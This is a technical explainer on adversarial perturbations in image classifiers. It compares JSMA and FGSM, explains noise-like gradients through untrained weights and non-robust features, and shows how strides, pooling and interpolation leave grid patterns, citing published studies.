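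The study shows that people can usually read JSMA digits, although the error rate roughly doubled, from 4.7% to 10%. It doesn't support the paper's stronger claim that people can't perceive the perturbation, because nobody asked the participants whether an image looked altered. A person can easily read a 3 while noticing the white dots on it. For the same reason, the similar scores for brightened and darkened pixels don't show whether removed ink is harder to notice than added ink.

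### Comparing JSMA with FGSM

Without clipping, FGSM at ε = 0.25 changes each of the 784 pixels by 0.25, so the perturbation has an L2 norm of 7. JSMA changes about 32 pixels and leaves the rest untouched. If all 32 go from black to white, the L2 norm is about 5.7.

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) ran both attacks on the same networks, using 100 images from each dataset. FGSM was untargeted, and the JSMA results here are for turning each class into the next, such as a 3 into a 4.

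| | FGSM, MNIST | JSMA, MNIST | FGSM, CIFAR-10 | JSMA, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 56.0% | 4.7% | 99.7% | 7.9% |
| Largest change (L∞) | 0.302 | 1.000 | 0.016 | 0.896 |
| L2 norm | 5.905 | 4.328 | 0.863 | 4.954 |
| Success rate | 46% | 71% | 85% | 100% |
| Seconds per image | 0.002 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 8.4 |

FGSM changed only 56% of the MNIST pixels because clipping undoes many of its steps on a black background. JSMA changed about 37 pixels per digit, which would give an L2 norm of around 6 if they had all gone from black to white. The measured norm was 4.3, so many of them were probably already grey, and most grey pixels in MNIST lie along the edges of strokes. Some of JSMA's changes probably look like bumps on the pen line, and the rest are the separate dots that people notice.

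Counting changed pixels suits simple black-and-white drawings much better than photographs. On digits, JSMA has a smaller L2 norm than FGSM and leaves most of the background clean. On colour photographs, FGSM needed to change each value by only about 4 out of 255, while JSMA still pushed its chosen pixels almost to the limit and had an L2 norm nearly six times as large.

Combey and colleagues made a similar comparison with an untargeted version of Taylor JSMA, which succeeded on every image. On MNIST, its average L2 norm was 3.49, compared with 12.80 for FGSM. However, they ran FGSM at the ε where it succeeded most often, which on MNIST was 0.75, enough to turn any digit uniform grey. On CIFAR-10, where that ε was 0.05, FGSM had a slightly smaller average L2 norm than Taylor JSMA (2.74 against 2.93).

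### Weaker specks, but more of them

JSMA doesn't have to turn pixels fully white. In *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, Wiyatno and Xu (2018) tested smaller steps with a more flexible "maximal" variant. At each step, it considers every class and both directions of change, so it can brighten one pair of pixels and darken the next. It stops as soon as the classifier gives any wrong label.

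With full steps on MNIST, this variant changed 14.9 pixels on average, with an L2 norm of 3.04. Wiyatno and Xu then used steps of 0.1 and allowed no pixel to change by more than 0.5. The number of changed pixels rose to 31.5, but the L2 norm fell to 1.71, and the success rate fell only from 100% to 98.2%. There were about twice as many specks, but they were much fainter, because the typical change per pixel was about 0.3 instead of 0.8. On CIFAR-10, the L2 norm fell even further, from 2.16 to 0.54, while the number of changed pixels rose from 17.4 to 23.3.

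Wiyatno and Xu found that digits made with smaller steps looked more like the originals, though they call this observation anecdotal. It fits the human study, in which people read digits with weaker changes about as well as clean ones. The harsh white dots thus come from changing as few pixels as possible, and an attacker can soften them with smaller steps.

### Colour images and faces

The search over pairs takes much more computation as images grow. An MNIST digit has 784 × 783 / 2 = 306,936 pairs of pixels. The original attack treats each colour channel as a separate value, so a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 values and about 75 million pairs. A full CelebA portrait of 178 × 218 pixels has about 6.8 billion pairs. JSMA searches the remaining pairs again after every change.

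Carlini and Wagner couldn't run JSMA on ImageNet photographs because of its search over pairs of pixels. They estimated that each step would need about 2³⁶ (69 billion) operations, and without the search over pairs, the success rate dropped dramatically. *Adversarial-Playground* (2017) describes a version for smaller images that narrows the search to as little as 15% of the pixels. On digits, it can halve the running time with about the same success rate. Combey and colleagues say that their own improved versions still don't scale to large images.

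Most published results for colour images therefore come from very small ones. Combey and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images and traffic signs, both at 32 × 32 pixels. Successful attacks with the original JSMA changed an average of 46 of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 test image. An untargeted version changed about 21 on the signs.

Results for faces are scarce. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020), a survey, explains how JSMA works in general, and *Fast Geometrically-Perturbed Adversarial Faces* (2018) cites JSMA's success rate of 97%, which comes from handwritten digits. We therefore have to partly infer how JSMA would look on a face. Since it can change one colour channel without changing the others, many of the specks should be coloured. A skin-coloured pixel with red, green and blue values of 0.85, 0.65 and 0.55 turns light violet if its blue value rises to 1,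 and dozens of such dots would be obvious on a cheek.

Other attacks that limit the number of changed pixels avoid the search over pairs. *PDPGD* (2021) lists several, including a version of PGD that keeps only a limited number of changes after each step and an attack that changes a single pixel. The one-pixel attack finds its pixel by trying many candidates and repeatedly improving the best ones. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack can also handle large photographs. On ImageNet, it changed an average of 410 pixels for a random target, less than 0.5% of the image. Xu and colleagues found that the largest change in each image averaged about 0.9 for the same attack on ImageNet, so these pixels can also stand out sharply from their surroundings.

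## Why do gradient-based perturbations look like noise?

Gradient-based perturbations look like noise because training only partly determines how a classifier responds to changes in an image's pixels. Neighbouring pixels in real images usually have similar values, so training mostly determines the response when they rise and fall together. The response when one rises and the other falls stays partly random, and an attacker who follows the gradient adds this randomness to the image. The perturbations also contain learned patterns, and researchers disagree about how far people can recognise them.

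### Weights that training never changes

The simplest case is a pixel that is always black, such as one in the corner of an MNIST digit. In a fully connected first layer, each hidden unit has its own weight for every pixel. For one training image, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight between pixel j and hidden unit i is

δᵢ × xⱼ

where xⱼ is the pixel's value and δᵢ is how fast the loss changes with the unit's total input. If xⱼ is 0 in every training image, this derivative is always 0, so the weight keeps its random starting value.

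The attacker calculates a different derivative, the input gradient at pixel j:

δ₁w₁ⱼ + δ₂w₂ⱼ + δ₃w₃ⱼ + …

The pixel's own value doesn't appear in this sum, so the gradient is generally not 0 even though the pixel is black. The gradient is a mixture of random starting weights and is as likely to be positive as negative. The next corner pixel has its own random weights, so the sign of its gradient is unrelated. Because FGSM keeps only the sign, it gives each of these pixels a full-size perturbation, however small the gradient is.

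Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. If each step multiplies a weight by 0.9999, 10,000 steps reduce an untrained weight to 37% of its starting value. This makes the corner fainter in an attack that follows the raw gradient, but not in FGSM, because a smaller weight still has the same sign.

Developers also often shift the pixel values so that their average is 0. Black then becomes a negative number, such as −0.4, so training does change the corner weights. But for any one hidden unit, it changes the weights of all the pixels that are always black by the same amount, and the differences between neighbouring weights remain random.

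### Neighbouring pixels that always match

The same reasoning applies inside a digit or a face. If two neighbouring pixels have identical values in every training image, the derivative δᵢ × xⱼ is the same for both, so training changes their weights by the same amount. If the weights start at 0.04 and −0.06 and training adds 0.03 to each, they end up at 0.07 and −0.03. Training has determined their sum, but the difference of 0.10 between them still comes from their random starting values.

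Raising one pixel by 0.01 and lowering the other by the same amount changes a linear score by 0.001, two and a half times the 0.0004 change from raising both. The attacker therefore makes one pixel lighter and the other darker, a combination that never occurs in the training images, and many such pairs on a cheek look like grain.

Neighbouring pixels in real images don't match perfectly, so training does affect the gap between their weights, but the effect is weaker the less the pixels differ. Principal component analysis (PCA) measures such differences across a whole dataset. It finds the combination of pixels along which the images vary most, then the one that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Low-ranked components, such as a fine alternation of light and dark, hardly vary across the images.

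Images vary little along most directions in image space. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that 153 of 784 components account for 95% of the variance in MNIST. In CIFAR-10, 216 of 3,072 components account for the same share.

Melamed and colleagues prove a version of the untrained-weight argument for networks with one hidden layer. They assume that the training images do not vary at all in ℓ of the d directions, and that training adjusts only the first layer. If k of the m hidden units are active for an image, the part of the input gradient that lies in the empty directions almost certainly has a length of at least

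√(kℓ / 2md)

With half the units active and half the directions empty, this is about 0.35. A small step along that part of the gradient would change the network's output by at least about 0.35 times the step's length, even though the direction contains no information about the images. Starting with smaller random weights or penalising large ones reduces this effect.

A large gradient doesn't guarantee that a small perturbation changes the label. Melamed and colleagues also prove that a small perturbation can change the label, but their proof requires far more empty directions than hidden units. For a 784-pixel image, this condition holds for at most three hidden units, so the theorem illustrates the mechanism but doesn't cover practical classifiers.

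Convolutional networks apply the same small filter at every position, so none of their first-layer weights are specific to a corner of the image. The argument about matching neighbours should still apply within each filter, because the pixels a filter covers are usually similar.

### Testing the low-ranked components

If this explanation is right, adversarial images should differ from clean ones most clearly in the low-ranked components. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) found this difference in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*. They computed each image's PCA coefficients and divided each coefficient by its usual spread in the training data. They then calculated the variance of the coefficients from the 700th onward for MNIST and from the 2,500th onward for CIFAR-10.

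For FGSM with a step of 10/255, this variance alone separated adversarial from clean images perfectly on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs. Every FGSM digit had a variance more than 10 billion standard deviations above the average for clean digits. For an iterative attack with steps of 1/255, the separation was still perfect on MNIST. A randomly chosen adversarial image had a higher variance than a randomly chosen clean one 92.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 92.4% on Tiny-ImageNet.

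Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, traced this large figure to a quirk of MNIST, its black borders. The last 74 components consist mainly of border pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images. Dividing by their tiny spread turns a barely grey border pixel into an enormous coefficient. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the test on CIFAR-10, which has no black borders, they found no detectable difference between adversarial and clean images.

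The reply shows that adversarial images don't need the low-ranked components, but it doesn't refute the finding about FGSM on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner used their own L2 attack, which looks for the smallest Euclidean change. On one CIFAR-10 network, its perturbations had an average L2 norm of 0.169, while an FGSM step of 10/255 has a norm of about 2.2 before clipping. Minimising the L2 norm discourages changes in directions that barely affect the label, whereas FGSM changes every pixel by the full step size. The two results would therefore be expected to differ if the sign function amplifies weak components of the gradient.

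Hendrycks and Gimpel had also tried to make adversarial images with normal variance in these coefficients. They failed on every MNIST digit and on 92% of CIFAR-10 images. Carlini and Wagner succeeded by allowing changes only in the high-ranked components, so a weak search probably caused the earlier failures.

They also tested whether removing the low-ranked components makes a classifier more robust. Fooling a fully connected network took nearly three times as much distortion when it received only the first 25 components of each digit as when it received all 784. This fits the derivation for fully connected layers. The same restriction did not help a convolutional network, so untrained directions in the image as a whole can't be the main reason convolutional networks are vulnerable.

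### Averaging the perturbations of 270 networks

Leftover starting weights differ between networks, so averaging the perturbations from many networks should largely cancel the weights' effect. Menn, Feng and Lee (2022) did this on a large scale in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*. They suspected that perturbations contain recognisable shapes, but that a single network's perturbation is noisy and shows only parts of them.

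They took 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes and attacked 270 networks. For each photograph and network, they made ten copies of the photograph with slightly different random noise and calculated a perturbation for each copy. They then averaged the 2,700 perturbations for each photograph. If the unwanted noise in these perturbations were independent, averaging would reduce its strength by a factor of about 52, the square root of 2,700. If the ten perturbations for each network shared the same unwanted noise, the factor would be about 16, the square root of 270.

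The average of the untargeted perturbations looked like a photographic negative of the object. Menn and colleagues call this masking, because adding the negative to the photograph reduces the contrast of the features that identify the object. To test how recognisable the object was in the perturbations, they inverted them, matched their brightness and contrast to those of ordinary photographs, and gave them to VGG16, a network they hadn't used to generate the perturbations. They also added sign-only versions of the perturbations, at ±0.02, to the original photographs and measured how many of the resulting images the test networks still classified correctly.

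| | BIM | Carlini and Wagner's attack | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 names the object, one network's perturbation | 5.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| VGG16 names the object, averaged perturbation | 56.0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| Accuracy under attack, one network's perturbation | 63.3% | 77.0% | 68.3% |
| Accuracy under attack, averaged perturbation | 13.2% | 19.7% | 15.2% |

People identified the class of the averaged BIM perturbations more accurately than VGG16 did. They were right 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing among 20 classes. The researchers split the 200 perturbations into four groups, had twelve people judge each group, and dropped the highest and lowest scores.

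Without an attack, the test networks classified 81.8% of the photographs correctly. Randomly adding or subtracting 0.02 at each pixel did not change this figure. The random and adversarial perturbations had the same L2 and L∞ norms, so their different effects on accuracy come entirely from how the signs are arranged.

The fall in accuracy from 63.3% to 13.2% mainly measures how well the perturbations transfer to other networks. The single-network perturbations came from ResNet50, and 63.3% is the average accuracy of three other networks. On ResNet50 itself, the single-network perturbations reduced accuracy to 0%, while the averaged ones reduced it to 13.0%. Averaging made the perturbations much better at fooling other networks but slightly worse at fooling ResNet50.

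Targeted attacks can add features instead of hiding them. When Menn and colleagues attacked a photograph of a Siamese cat with "tiger" as the target, the averaged and amplified perturbation turned the fur orange and strengthened the stripes. This didn't work for very different classes, such as a cat and a car. They suggest that the changes in such cases differ from network to network, so the features cancel out in the average.

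### Checkerboards and halos

Averaging can reveal a checkerboard pattern rather than the object. Menn and colleagues also added up perturbations from a single network for 1,000 noisy copies of the same photograph. The patterns were faint when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05. At 0.6, they were clearer and repeated at different intervals. Averaging over copies can only remove what changes with the added noise, so a grid that comes from the network's own structure would remain. The researchers suspected a link to the checkerboard artefacts described in earlier work but didn't test the cause.

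They also noticed halos around many objects, which they couldn't explain. When they gave the networks pure random noise, each network strongly favoured one label. VGG16 labelled 98.9% of 1,000 noise images "doormat", and another network labelled 99.3% "chain mail". The researchers speculate that networks default to classes with simple grids when an image contains nothing else they can identify.

### Does the visible shape do the damage?

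Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested the shapes more closely in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, but left out the checkerboard experiment. They split the averaged perturbations into the parts covering the object and the background. Perturbing only the object reduced accuracy from 81.8% to 32.2–37.0%, depending on the attack. Perturbing only the background reduced it to 60.6–69.0%, even though the background was larger.

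This shows that the object's region matters most, but not that its readable shape is the reason. Classifiers probably depend more on the object than on the background, so an unreadable pattern might also be more effective there than in the background. The background result is hard to explain by shape alone, since random noise over the whole image had practically no effect.

Other checks make it unlikely that the averaging method created the shapes. The shapes still appeared, though less clearly, when Menn and colleagues averaged over networks without adding noise to the photographs. They also appeared with two attacks that try out changes instead of calculating gradients. The researchers didn't clip pixel values, because clipping can imprint the photograph on the perturbation. With clipping, a white pixel can only get darker, so it would look bright in the inverted perturbation.

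On MNIST, the original digit can be recognizable even in a perturbation made from one network. A test network identified the digit from 46% of the single-network perturbations made with Carlini and Wagner's attack, and from 44% of the averaged ones. For BIM, averaging raised the figure from 18% to 57%. The attack therefore affects how noisy a perturbation looks, even when the classifier and the digits are the same.

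### Predictive patterns that people can't read

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer a different explanation. They call a feature useful if it is correlated with the correct label, and robust if it stays correlated under any change the attacker is allowed to make. A useful feature that an attacker can easily reverse is non-robust. Training rewards accuracy regardless of robustness, so classifiers learn both kinds. Ilyas and colleagues argue that people cannot understand the non-robust ones.

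Their main experiment starts with a CIFAR-10 image, such as a dog, and perturbs it slightly until a classifier labels it "cat". They then change the image's label to "cat". After doing this for the whole training set, with a randomly chosen target for each image, they train a new classifier on the result. To a person, the images look almost unchanged and the labels look wrong. Yet the new classifier gets 63.3% of unaltered test images right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

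They also relabelled every class as another according to a fixed rule. If all dogs are labelled "cats", a classifier that learns the visible shape of a dog will get real dogs wrong. Accuracy on ordinary test images was still 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore contain information about the target class that also occurs in real pictures of it, because another network couldn't learn to recognise real cats from random effects of the first network's starting weights.

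Their theoretical model gives a reason why such learned patterns might also lie in low-variance directions. Suppose two classes have averages of +1 and −1 in one direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and averages of +0.1 and −0.1 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both directions separate the classes equally well. The best linear classifier divides each average by the variance in that direction, so its weights are 1 and 10. The input gradient is ten times as strong in the direction where images vary little, even though training has determined both weights.

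Menn and colleagues suggest that recognisable features of the target class partly explain the results of the relabelling experiment. Their evidence is limited because they found such features mainly between similar classes, while Ilyas and colleagues used targets regardless of similarity. But the relabelling experiment doesn't test whether people could recognise the learned patterns after averaging and amplification. For example, a faint tiger stripe could be easy for an attacker to reverse and still be recognisable to a person once it is strong enough.

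*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) takes this middle position. It proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of visible ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, both explanations can be right. Masking explains why averaged perturbations resemble the object, and non-robust features explain why a classifier can learn from images that seem mislabelled.

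### Separating shared patterns from one network's quirks

Ilyas and colleagues allow that adversarial examples can have causes other than non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such causes matter. The paper attacks one network with PGD and checks whether four others, which differ only in their random starting weights, also react to the perturbation. If the other networks hardly react, the paper calls the adversarial image a bug.

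On CIFAR-10, 39.6% of successful attacks at ε = 3/255 fell below the loosest threshold Crawford and colleagues used for a bug, but only 0.2% did at ε = 8/255. Small perturbations thus often depend on one network's quirks, while larger ones mostly use patterns that the networks share. Leftover starting weights are a plausible source of these quirks, although the study didn't test this directly.

Repeating the relabelling experiments gave 62.0% accuracy for random targets, close to the original result, and 33.4% for the fixed rule, lower than the original. With perturbations designed not to transfer to the other networks, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, about the level of guessing. When images with these perturbations underwent small random changes such as cropping, rotation and colour shifts, the attacked network returned to the original label 85.7% of the time, whereas ordinary PGD images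 kept their target label 95.1% of the time.

### Gradients that follow visible shapes

How noisy a gradient looks depends on how the network was trained. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) found that, compared with standard training, adversarial training produces networks whose gradients look much more orderly and follow edges and other visible features. Adversarial images made against these networks often show traits of another class instead of grain.

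Menn and colleagues explain this with an example similar to the matching pixels above. Weights of 0.07 and −0.03 have the same effect as 0.02 and 0.02 whenever the two pixels are equal. But an attacker can exploit the difference between the unequal weights. Adversarial training tends to shrink the gradient, which favours the equal pair, so neighbouring pixels end up with similar gradients.

In the model from Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training makes the classifier behave as if every direction varied more than it does. It replaces a variance s with

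s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

where λ is smaller for stronger attacks. With λ = 10, the two weights in the earlier example change from 1 and 10 to about 0.84 and 0.73. The direction with little variation no longer dominates, so the gradient points more directly from one class average to the other.

Adversarial training also makes networks harder to attack through shared patterns. Crawford and colleagues measured the smallest L∞ change that manipulates such patterns, and found that adversarial training raised the average from 0.013 to 0.051 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.021 to 0.045 on SVHN. Training a network to tolerate small changes in its weights made bugs less common but left the CIFAR-10 average at 0.013. Reducing a network's individual quirks therefore doesn't necessarily make its learned patterns more robust.

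*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautions that much of the early evidence for orderly gradients came from looking at pictures. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) measured the effect by comparing gradients with separate estimates of how to change an image to make it more probable. On CIFAR-10, the similarity increased with robustness up to an intermediate level and then fell, so more adversarial training doesn't always produce a clearer gradient.

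The proposed reason is that these networks react less to changes that make an image less realistic than to changes between realistic images. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses this explanation to justify relying on adversarially trained networks to find meaningful image changes that alter a classifier's decision. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) instead considers the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, and relates the set's number of dimensions to the network's accuracy under attack. The more dimensions the set has, the more ways an image can change without the network losing confidence, including ways that look meaningless to people.

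Orderly gradients are also useful for generating images. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) trains a classifier on PGD images so that its gradients can guide a picture towards a chosen class. The paper cites earlier work showing that an ordinary classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. With the two matching pixels, for example, adding 5 to one weight and subtracting 5 from the other doesn't change the output for any image where the pixels are equal, but it gives the attacker huge gradients of opposite sign for them.

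## Why do the patterns repeat within an image and from one image to the next?

A perturbation can repeat within an image as a regular grid, because most convolutional networks shrink the image in steps, and each step treats pixels differently depending on their position. An attack can also produce much the same perturbation for many images, because the classifier responds to all of them in a similar way.

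### How a stride leaves a grid

A convolution multiplies a small patch of the image by a block of weights called the kernel, adds up the products, and moves to the next patch. The stride is the number of pixels it moves each time. With a stride of 2, the output is half as high and half as wide as the input, which saves computation in later layers.

Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give an example with a 16 × 16 image and a 2 × 2 kernel applied with a stride of 2. The kernel's top row is 1, 1 and its bottom row is 1, −1. The patches don't overlap, so the image divides into 64 blocks of four pixels. In each block, the kernel multiplies the bottom-right pixel by −1 and the other three by 1. If the loss is the sum of the 64 outputs, its gradient is −1 at the bottom-right pixel of every block and 1 at the other three. The gradient is therefore 64 copies of the kernel, whatever the image shows.

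FGSM with ε = 0.03 would brighten three pixels in each block by 0.03 and darken the fourth by 0.03. On a uniform grey area, this leaves a grid of dots at every second pixel in both directions, each 0.06 darker than its neighbours.

With a stride of 1, the same kernel produces no lattice. Every pixel away from the edges is multiplied by each of the four weights, so its gradient is 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, and FGSM brightens the whole interior evenly. On the network with a stride of 2, however, the lattice raises the loss by 4ε per block, while even brightening raises it by only 2ε.

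In a real network, the later layers give each output its own gradient. If the gradient is 0.5 for one block's output and −2 for the next, the first block receives 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and the second receives −2, −2, −2, 2. After FGSM, the second block therefore has a light dot instead of a dark one. Most layers also have many kernels, and their patterns add together, so the grid should be clearest where neighbouring outputs have similar gradients.

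### Uneven coverage

*Fixed Smooth Convolutional Layer for Avoiding Checkerboard Artifacts in CNNs* (Kinoshita and Kiya, 2020) writes the gradient of a strided convolution as a transposed convolution, an operation that image generators use to enlarge pictures. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) describes the backward pass as inserting zeros between the gradients of the outputs before applying the kernel. If the kernel fills these gaps unevenly, a periodic pattern remains.

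*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) attributes much of the unevenness to kernels whose size isn't a multiple of the stride. With a stride of 2, a kernel three pixels wide covers every other pixel twice and the rest once. In two dimensions, a 3 × 3 kernel covers some pixels once, some twice and some four times, so with equal weights some pixels receive four times the gradient of others. A 4 × 4 kernel covers every pixel equally often, but its weights can still produce a grid, as in the 2 × 2 example.

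In the extreme case, a 1 × 1 kernel with a stride of 2 reads one pixel in four, so only a quarter of the positions receive any gradient. If such a layer were the only connection to the image, FGSM would leave the other three quarters unchanged. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) point out in *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* that ResNet34 and ResNet50, two widely used image classifiers, contain these layers. In both networks, these layers sit in shortcuts alongside larger kernels, which still pass gradient to the skipped positions.

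Herdt and colleagues used gradients to reconstruct a picture from the internal values of two ResNet34 networks. The standard network's reconstruction contained noise, which they attribute to its strided layers. The comparison network instead shrinks its internal maps by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values. Both networks were untrained, so training can't have caused the difference between the reconstructions.

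### Max-pooling and stacked layers

Many networks also shrink their internal maps by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch. The backward pass sends the whole gradient to that value's position, since slightly changing the other values wouldn't affect the output. Average-pooling takes the mean of the patch and divides the gradient equally. For a patch of four values whose output has a gradient of 1.2, the result is:

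| Value in the patch | Gradient with max-pooling | Gradient with average-pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |

If the max-pooling patches don't overlap, each has one largest value, but its position depends on the image, so the resulting pattern is less regular than the grid from a stride. Odena and colleagues saw both regular checkerboards and a less organised fine pattern in images optimised with a network's gradients, and they believe max-pooling causes the less organised pattern.

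Several such layers can leave grids with different spacings. After the first layer halves the map, each step across it spans two pixels of the image, so a second layer with a stride of 2 leaves a pattern that repeats every 4 pixels, and a third leaves one that repeats every 8. A network that halves its maps five times could leave patterns that repeat every 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels, although the earlier layers may blur the coarser ones. This would explain why Menn and colleagues saw checkerboards with different intervals when they summed perturbations from one network.

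Odena and colleagues showed the effect of stacking transposed convolutions in image generators. When the last two layers used them, the images had patterns that repeated every 2 and 4 pixels, but when only the last layer did, the patterns repeated every 2 pixels. These patterns were visible even before training. They disappeared when the researchers replaced all the transposed convolutions with ordinary resizing followed by a convolution.

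They also showed that a classifier's gradients can leave a grid in images made by another network. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator learns from the gradients of a discriminator, which classifies images as real or generated. When the discriminator's first layer had a stride of 2, the generated images had a strong pattern that repeated every 2 pixels. The pattern was very mild when that layer used an ordinary convolution instead. The researchers suggested that uneven gradients might also make adversarial images more effective, but they didn't investigate this.

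### Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) measured how much fine texture each layer adds to the gradient, aiming to improve maps that show which pixels influence a classifier's decision. They used a Fourier transform to split the gradient into waves, from broad changes in brightness to alternation between neighbouring pixels. For each frequency, they averaged the strength of the waves over all directions, then fitted a straight line to the resulting curve. The more steeply the line falls, the less fine texture the gradient contains.

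In ResNet50, the amount of fine texture jumped at each step where the network shrinks its feature maps, and a checkerboard became visible in the gradient. An untrained ResNet50 had a similar profile. A version with average-pooling had much less fine texture, but it replaced both the max-pooling and the strided convolutions, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

The results for VGG16 are easier to interpret, because this older network shrinks its maps only by max-pooling. Max-pooling again added fine texture at the start of each block, while the convolutions in between tended to smooth the gradient. Average-pooling reduced the fine texture to below the level after an ordinary convolution. When Muzellec and colleagues changed the stride of the max-pooling layers, a stride of 1 added less fine texture than a stride of 2, but increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made no significant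 difference.

These experiments show that pooling affects the texture of gradients. We can fairly safely infer that the same texture appears in an FGSM image, since FGSM takes its signs directly from the gradient. A gradient can have a strong high-frequency component without containing a grid, because the leftover random weights discussed earlier also produce fine texture, and *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that taking a gradient amplifies high-frequency features in general.

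*D-square-B* (2020) offers a different explanation. It describes an attack on a network's internal values that produced checkerboards in some adversarial images, often when the attack used VGG16. The paper suggests that the attack may have caused them by limiting each internal value independently of its neighbours. Penalizing changes that differed from neighbouring ones largely removed the pattern. Pooling could still be the source, since a smoothness penalty would suppress a grid whatever its cause.

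### Removing the grid

Kinoshita and Kiya insert a fixed smoothing layer before each strided convolution. In the 2 × 2 example, a layer that averages every 2 × 2 patch would give each interior pixel a gradient of (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 4 = 0.5, so the grid would vanish. They confirmed on a small network that the grid disappeared from the gradient. The layer also raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 81.2% to 86.2% for ResNet-18 and from 85.2% to 86.3% for ResNet-101, although the researchers trained both without the usual cropping and flipping of images.

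Herdt and colleagues tried changing only how the gradient is calculated, leaving the classifier as it is. They shifted the gradient by up to one pixel in each direction and averaged the four copies, which again gave 0.5 everywhere in their example. They also replaced each strided convolution with two ordinary convolutions and bilinear downsampling between them, and trained the new layers to imitate the old ones. ResNet50 classified almost as well without the strided convolutions, with accuracy falling from 76.15% to 76.05%.

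Both methods left the first strided convolution unchanged because the researchers were interested in gradients at deeper layers. An attacker could smooth the gradient at that layer too to get a cleaner image, but the attack would be weaker for the same ε because the unmodified classifier still responds most strongly to the lattice.

### Networks without pooling, and vision transformers

If this account is right, a convolutional network that never skips or selects positions should leave no regular grid, though its gradients could still look grainy. Comparing its adversarial images with those from a network that does skip or select positions requires care, because architecture can also affect how large a perturbation the attack needs. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) reports that average-pooling made networks more robust than strided or max-pooling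 layers, based on 20 trained networks for each design. At the same ε, a cleaner-looking image might therefore also be less likely to fool the network.

Vision transformers, a less obvious case, cut the image into fixed squares, often 16 × 16 pixels, and turn each square into a list of numbers called a token. For squares of that size, this step is mathematically a convolution with a 16 × 16 kernel and a stride of 16, so attacks should show faint patterns that repeat every 16 pixels, with seams between the squares. The repetition should be inexact, because the later layers give each token a different gradient and the first layer has hundreds of kernels. Muzellec and colleagues describe vision transformers as having neither max-pooling nor strides, although the token step has a stride, and filtering out high frequencies helped transformers less than it helped convolutional networks.

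*On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) shows that an attack's effect can depend on how it lines up with these squares. It compares adversarial patches that exactly cover one token with patches of the same size that cover a quarter of each of four tokens. On DeiT-S, a normally trained transformer, the aligned patches raised the loss much more, although both kinds reduced accuracy to 0%. An adversarially trained DeiT-S didn't show the same difference. The experiment didn't measure whether a perturbation of the whole image repeats from square to square.

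Recent papers mostly assume that the explanation for convolutional networks is correct. Shu cites the inserted zeros as a known effect and corrects for them. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) attributes the poor performance of gradient-based explanations to pooling and uses the filter from *Saliency Strikes Back*. Neither tests whether the grid in an adversarial image disappears when the network has no strides or pooling.

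### The same grid in thousands of street scenes

Kapoor, Bär and colleagues (2020), in *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense*, looked for grids in the adversarial perturbations themselves. They attacked networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They calculated the frequency spectrum of each perturbation for 2,975 pictures and averaged the spectra. A pattern that repeats regularly in an image produces regularly spaced peaks in its spectrum. For a network called ICNet, almost every attacked image had the same grid of peaks.

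Changing ε from 5 to 20 out of 255, or the number of steps from 10 to 50, had little effect on the grid. The grid also appeared with all four attack methods. One of these computes a single perturbation that works on many images, so some similarity between images was inevitable, but others compute a new perturbation for each image. A second network, FCN, produced a box-shaped spectrum instead of a grid.

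ICNet resizes its internal maps by interpolation in six places. When Kapoor and colleagues changed only the interpolation method, the grid changed, and it became weaker with more advanced methods. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of two networks, because those networks differ in many other ways.

The researchers then built a filter that weakens the frequencies where perturbations are usually strong relative to the image, averaged it over the training images, and applied it to new ones. Accuracy under attack, measured by how well the predicted regions overlap with the correct ones, rose by about 6 percentage points for ICNet and 3 for FCN. A filter built from one attack raised accuracy across all the attacks by an average of 8 points for ICNet and 3.4 for FCN. A fixed filter could hardly produce these gains if every image or attack had its own characteristic frequencies.

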